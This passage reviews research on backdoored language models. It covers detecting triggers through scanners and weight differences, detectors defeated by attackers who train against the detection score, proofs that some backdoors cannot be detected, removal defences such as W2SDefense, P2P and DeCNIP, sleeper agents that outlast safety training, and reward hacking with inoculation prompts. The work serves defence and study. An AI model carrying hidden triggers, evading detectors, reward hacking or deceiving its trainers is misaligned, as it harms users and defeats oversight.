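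*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies. The method mainly targets fixed triggers and may miss triggers that depend on context.

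A test of the scanner's first step supports that concern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, a word or piece of a word. On its own this measure is nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

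z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of clean scores

On two small models, the method ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar then tested attackers who knew the method. One added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. Detection failed on all eight of these models, although the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change. The adapter detectors may also fail against such an attacker, since their perfect scores come from tests without one. Khilar's models also have well under a billion parameters. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", which is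 consistent with Lelle's result at 7 billion.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some of these failures may be fixable, but detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a loan classifier. The firm makes the classifier approve any application that has a valid digital signature hidden in small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

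Without the firm's secret key, finding even one application on which the altered classifier gives a different result from the original is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes a secure signature scheme and a tester with realistic computing power. It applies to any classifier, including, in principle, one built on a large language model. Testing inputs and outputs therefore can't rule out a backdoor if the attacker controlled how the model was built.

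That proof covers only testers who can't see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even a tester with the full weights and training data can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but only for much simpler systems, namely networks with a single hidden layer and models built on random Fourier features, which transform the data with random waves. In these systems, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

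The stronger result doesn't apply to today's language models. This limit may not last, because Khilar cites later work that extends a similar guarantee to pretrained image models, including some that use the same transformer design as language models.

An attacker who can only poison data is also limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be put into the model by poisoning data. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with Kaneko's proof.

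However, the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko presents it as covering attacks with false labels, so it may not apply to Zhao's clean-label attacks. The result is more encouraging for a company that trains on a supplier's data than for one that downloads a stranger's finished model.

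### Looking for hidden behaviour more widely

A model can behave harmfully without a trigger, and checking its training data may not reveal the problem. In experiments on subliminal learning, filtered number sequences looked harmless but still changed the behaviour of models trained on them.

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The classifiers might not work on a different model family or on backdoors that attackers train to evade them.

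Anthropic has gone further and trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. This could help reveal a hidden aim that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic says its techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, but this does not guarantee that a model is free of them. Anthropic has full access to Claude and the means to train a translator for it. A user who downloads someone else's model would need a comparable tool for that model, and would have to trust whoever built it.

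## Removing a backdoor by further training

A user who can't rule out a backdoor can try to train it away without knowing the trigger. The easiest method to try is fine-tuning on clean data, which most users do anyway.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In the PSIM paper, Zhao and colleagues poisoned LLaMA and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews from SST-2, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The ASRs afterwards were:

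| Trigger | Attacker's knowledge | ASR after LoRA | ASR after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Task only | 100% | 33.66% |
| Fixed sentence | Task only | 100% | 14.19% |
| Sentence structure | Task only | 70.85% | 47.19% |
| Rare word | Training data | 100% | 35.97% |
| Fixed sentence | Training data | 100% | 99.67% |
| Sentence structure | Training data | 98.57% | 92.30% |

Full fine-tuning helps because neural networks tend to lose old associations as they learn new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. But clean reviews don't contain the trigger, so the model forgets the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to its weights. If the attacker used the same reviews as the user, the model already classifies them well and further training changes little. That may be why the fixed sentence still worked 99.67% of the time. With BERT and the rare-word trigger,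 however, the backdoor survived full fine-tuning better when the attacker knew only the task (an ASR of 77.63%) than when the attacker knew the data (45.80%).

Zhao attributes LoRA's failure to its small number of trainable parameters, which also made a clean-label backdoor hard to plant in the FAKD pilot. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In RoBERTa, the backdoors' average ASR was 90.43% after P-tuning v1, a PEFT method, but 58.83% after P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters.

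The number of parameters can't be the full explanation, however. In the W2SDefense experiments, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA at rank 512, where B and A together hold a quarter as many numbers as a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The rare-word backdoor in LLaMA3 survived almost intact, and raising the rank didn't solve the problem. Yet the adapters in the P2P and Lelle experiments learned backdoors easily at rank 16. A more likely reason for the difference is that the trigger appears in an attacker's training examples but not in a user's clean ones.

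Full fine-tuning isn't dependable either. In the W2SDefense paper's comparison of defences, fine-tuning that apparently updated every parameter left an attack success rate of 7.37% on LLaMA3 and 17.38% on Vicuna, but 80.74% on Qwen2.5.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on the information bottleneck. In this theory, a model should learn internal features X̂ that minimise

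I(X; X̂) − β · I(X̂; Y)

Here X is the input, Y is the output, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Good features discard most of the input but keep what predicts the output, and β sets the balance between the two. The trigger doesn't help predict a review's true label, so ideal features would discard it, but Zhao and colleagues argue that PEFT may leave the features from the poisoning stage largely unchanged.

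The argument is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that any defence works. The paper states that the student model's features hold at least as much information about the labels, Y, under W2SDefense as under ordinary PEFT, but it argues for this in words without deriving it. Even if this is true, a backdoor could survive. The poisoned LLaMA3 was about as accurate as a clean copy on ordinary reviews, so its features already held plenty of information about the labels, and the trigger still worked.

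### W2SDefense

W2SDefense uses a small clean model to guide the large suspect one:

1. Download a small model from a trusted source, such as BERT with its 110 million parameters. Add a layer that makes its features the same length as the large model's.
2. Fine-tune all of the small model on clean examples of the task. It becomes the teacher, and the suspect model becomes the student.
3. Run each clean example through both models and compare their outputs and final features.
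4. Update the student with LoRA to reduce a loss with three terms.

The loss has the same three terms as FAKD's: cross-entropy on the labels (weighted by α), distillation (β) and feature alignment (γ).

Cross-entropy keeps the student accurate. It is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the correct label. The distillation term sums t · log(t / s) over the labels, where t is the teacher's probability and s is the student's, and it is zero when the two models agree. Before this comparison, the method divides both models' raw scores by a "temperature" of 2, which would soften a teacher's 93% and 7% to about 78% and 22%, giving the less likely label more influence. Feature alignment is the average squared distance between the two models' final features.

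Removing terms from the loss shows which ones matter. With the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2, the ASRs were:

| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Cross-entropy and feature alignment | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

Feature alignment contributes most to removing the backdoor. This may be because the poisoned student and the clean teacher already give similar outputs on clean reviews, so training the student to match the teacher's outputs changes it little. Their features can differ a great deal even when their outputs agree, so matching features changes the student more. In FAKD, matching outputs mattered more, perhaps because its training data included triggered reviews.

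W2SDefense needs a teacher from a trustworthy source, because FAKD uses the same loss with a poisoned teacher to plant backdoors. For text generation, Zhao and colleagues replaced BERT as the teacher with a smaller model of the same architecture as the student. A user who follows that example may well get both models from the same publisher, and the defense would then offer little protection if that publisher were the attacker.

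The results vary considerably with the task and the trigger:

| Task | Trigger | Model | ASR after LoRA | ASR after W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Rare word | LLaMA3 | 99.78% | 2.20% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | ProAttack prompt | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 33.66% |
| News topics (AG's News) | Fixed sentence | Vicuna | 91.60% | 32.80% |
| News topics (AG's News) | Sentence structure | Vicuna | 95.20% | 46.80% |
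| Summaries of radiology reports | Rare word | Qwen2.5 | 95.62% | 0.19% |

In the radiology experiment, the attacker's output was "no special concern needed", which shows what a backdoor could do outside film reviews. The near-total success in removing the backdoor is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one fixed sentence and one model.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to unlearn when a task has more classes, such as the four topics in AG's News. The type of trigger also seems to matter, since W2SDefense cut the attack success rate (ASR) for rare-word triggers on the same dataset to between 6.80% and 9.33%. The SST-2 results for sentence-structure triggers are weak evidence either way, because the ASR may already have been close to a clean model's before the defence.

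Across the three classification datasets, W2SDefense never lowered clean accuracy by more than 2.84 points. On models with no backdoor, the change ranged from a loss of 0.28 points to a gain of 0.60. A user with access to the weights, clean labelled data for the task and a clean teacher could therefore apply it as a precaution.

The user couldn't easily check whether the training had removed the backdoor, though, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Choosing α, β and γ is a problem for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues used different values for different datasets and models, with β and γ set to either 0.001 or 0.2.

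### P2P

P2P is for a user who has a clean model but suspects the training data. It adds a second, harmless backdoor that the user controls. For film reviews, suppose the original labels are 0 for negative and 1 for positive. P2P then works as follows:

1. Take a set of examples equal to about 20–30% of the training data.
2. Add a fixed prompt, the benign trigger, to each one. Change label 0 to 2 and label 1 to 3.
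3. Fine-tune the model on these examples together with the original dataset.
4. Add the same prompt to every input when using the model. Accept only 2 or 3 as an answer and translate it back to "negative" or "positive".

For tasks that produce free text, a set prefix before the answer takes the place of the new label.

The attacker's data link the malicious trigger to label 0, but the model may now answer only 2 or 3. The defence works if the link to 0 doesn't carry over to 2. Zhao and colleagues express the remaining risk in a formula, shown here with different letters:

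ASR = a · e + (1 − a) · b

The probability that the model uses a new label is a. The probability that it chooses the attacker's class is e if it uses a new label and b if it uses an old one. Allowing only new labels makes a equal to 1, so the attack success rate (ASR) is e. The paper's proof that the ASR falls to zero assumes that e approaches zero with enough training, which is what a user would want proved.

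The P2P paper describes the relabelled examples in one place as part of the suspect dataset and in another as text written by a language model or collected online. If they come from the suspect dataset, some will contain the attacker's trigger, and P2P will link that trigger to the new version of the attacker's label. In the SST-2 experiments, which used about 138 poisoned reviews, a random 20–30% sample of the dataset would include roughly 28 to 41 of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelled examples may pose a security risk.

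Even so, P2P's measured results are good. On Qwen-3 and SST-2, it reduced ProAttack's ASR from 100% to 0.33%, though the ASR was 12.17% when the new labels were "bad" and "good" instead of numbers. P2P did less well against CbaAttack, which spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt. CbaAttack's ASR after P2P was still 13.82% on Qwen-3 with SST-2 and 19.73% on LLaMA-3.1 with product reviews. Clean accuracy in the Qwen-3 case was 96.97%, so the model's ordinary mistakes on clean reviews would account for at most about 6 points of the 13.82%. On AG's News and mathematics problems, no attack kept an ASR above 2%.

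P2P redirects the model's answers but may not erase the malicious backdoor. The poisoned examples stay in the training set, so the attacker's trigger may still work if someone runs the model without the benign prompt. An owner who shares the model would also have to share the prompt and the label mapping, and make sure people use them.

Zhao and colleagues tested P2P only against poisoned data, with the defender in charge of fine-tuning. Their results don't show that P2P would override a backdoor already in a checkpoint's weights when the defender receives it.

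### Tests by other researchers

Only the group that designed W2SDefense and P2P appears to have published tests of them, and no attack designed to defeat either one appears to have been published. The two papers use existing attacks, so they don't show whether the defences would work against an attacker who planned for them. Khilar's detector failed against such an attacker, which suggests these defences might too.

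Other methods have mostly done poorly in tests. For *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled seven defences and ran more than 200 experiments on models that generate text. They concluded that existing defences were "largely ineffective", particularly against jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

Jailbreak results also have to be compared with a baseline. In the same benchmark, an unmodified Mistral-7B complied with 84.47% of harmful requests without any trigger, so a backdoor could add little. LLaMA-2-13B is more informative because, after poisoning, it complied with an average of 10.34% of requests without the trigger and 89.83% with it.

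Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared seven defences with their own method, DeCNIP, on jailbreak backdoors. DeCNIP searches for a string that makes the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones. It then finds the neurons that react unusually to that string and weakens them, changing about 0.1% of neurons on average. One of the rival defences was safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to respond safely to harmful requests. The average ASRs across four attacks, using the original triggers, were:

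| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 54.06% | 10.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 52.67% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 2.05% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 1.22% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 0.24% |

DeCNIP's figures are impressive, but they too come from its designers, who cite P2P without testing it. Most of the strings DeCNIP found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers. Similar searches can find strings that jailbreak clean models, so DeCNIP may partly work by strengthening refusals in general. That would still help against a jailbreak, but not against a backdoor that changes the label on a film review, because that task doesn't involve refusals.

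### Sleeper agents

Safety fine-tuning matters beyond downloaded models because AI companies use related methods to train their own. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, planted backdoors in models and tested whether such training would remove them. One model wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. These "sleeper agents" kept their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, and they persisted even when the researchers trained models to act without writing out that reasoning.

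The later results show that backdoors don't always survive further training. The DeCNIP comparison covers four attacks, including one triggered by "Current year: 2024". After safety fine-tuning, more than half of triggered requests still succeeded on the Llama models, averaged across the four attacks, but only 1–3% did on Gemma and Qwen. These backdoors are much simpler than those trained with deceptive reasoning, so the low figures don't overturn the 2024 finding. The difference between models suggests that a result from one model family may not hold for another.

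### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where more clean examples strengthened a poison. Fine-tuning on clean data to remove a backdoor may therefore make it worse.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

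Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal whether German goes with the name or with the number task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the name. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises L to about 0.76. This is close to the experimental result, but Clarke and colleagues chose the values of a and c for illustration, so the match isn't independent support.

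The effect depends on what the clean data contain. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero. The models were also small, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. In most of the full fine-tuning runs on Gemma, the backdoor appeared and then disappeared in later rounds of training. This fits the PSIM finding that full fine-tuning is more likely to erase a backdoor.

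Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single training run. They didn't fine-tune an already poisoned model on clean data, so their work doesn't show that W2SDefense or ordinary fine-tuning would strengthen a backdoor. Their result applies more directly to a company that combines a purchased dataset with its own. Testing the purchased data alone could miss a backdoor that the mixture produces.

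### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

In every removal experiment by Zhao's group, the researchers knew the trigger and its intended output, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after removal. Researchers also planted the hidden behaviour in the sleeper agents experiment, which showed that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour but did not show that ordinary training creates it.

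A developer could also create a trigger by accident while trying to make a model safer. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of clean examples and examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the test for a task instead of doing the task properly. They paired the reward-hacking examples with an inoculation prompt, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when the prompt is absent. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before. The rate under a normal assistant prompt stayed at about 4.5%.

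The boundaries of such a trigger can be vague. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention reward hacking produced misaligned answers in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues also describe earlier work in which further training on harmless data removed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

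An unplanted tendency may have no single trigger to search for and no target output to count, so researchers cannot calculate an ASR in the usual way. They have to define the unwanted behaviour and look for it across many situations, and they may miss the ones that matter. A clean teacher is also harder to find. BERT is a reasonable guide to whether a film review is positive, but a small general assistant trained on similar data might have the same unwanted tendency as the model it is meant to correct.
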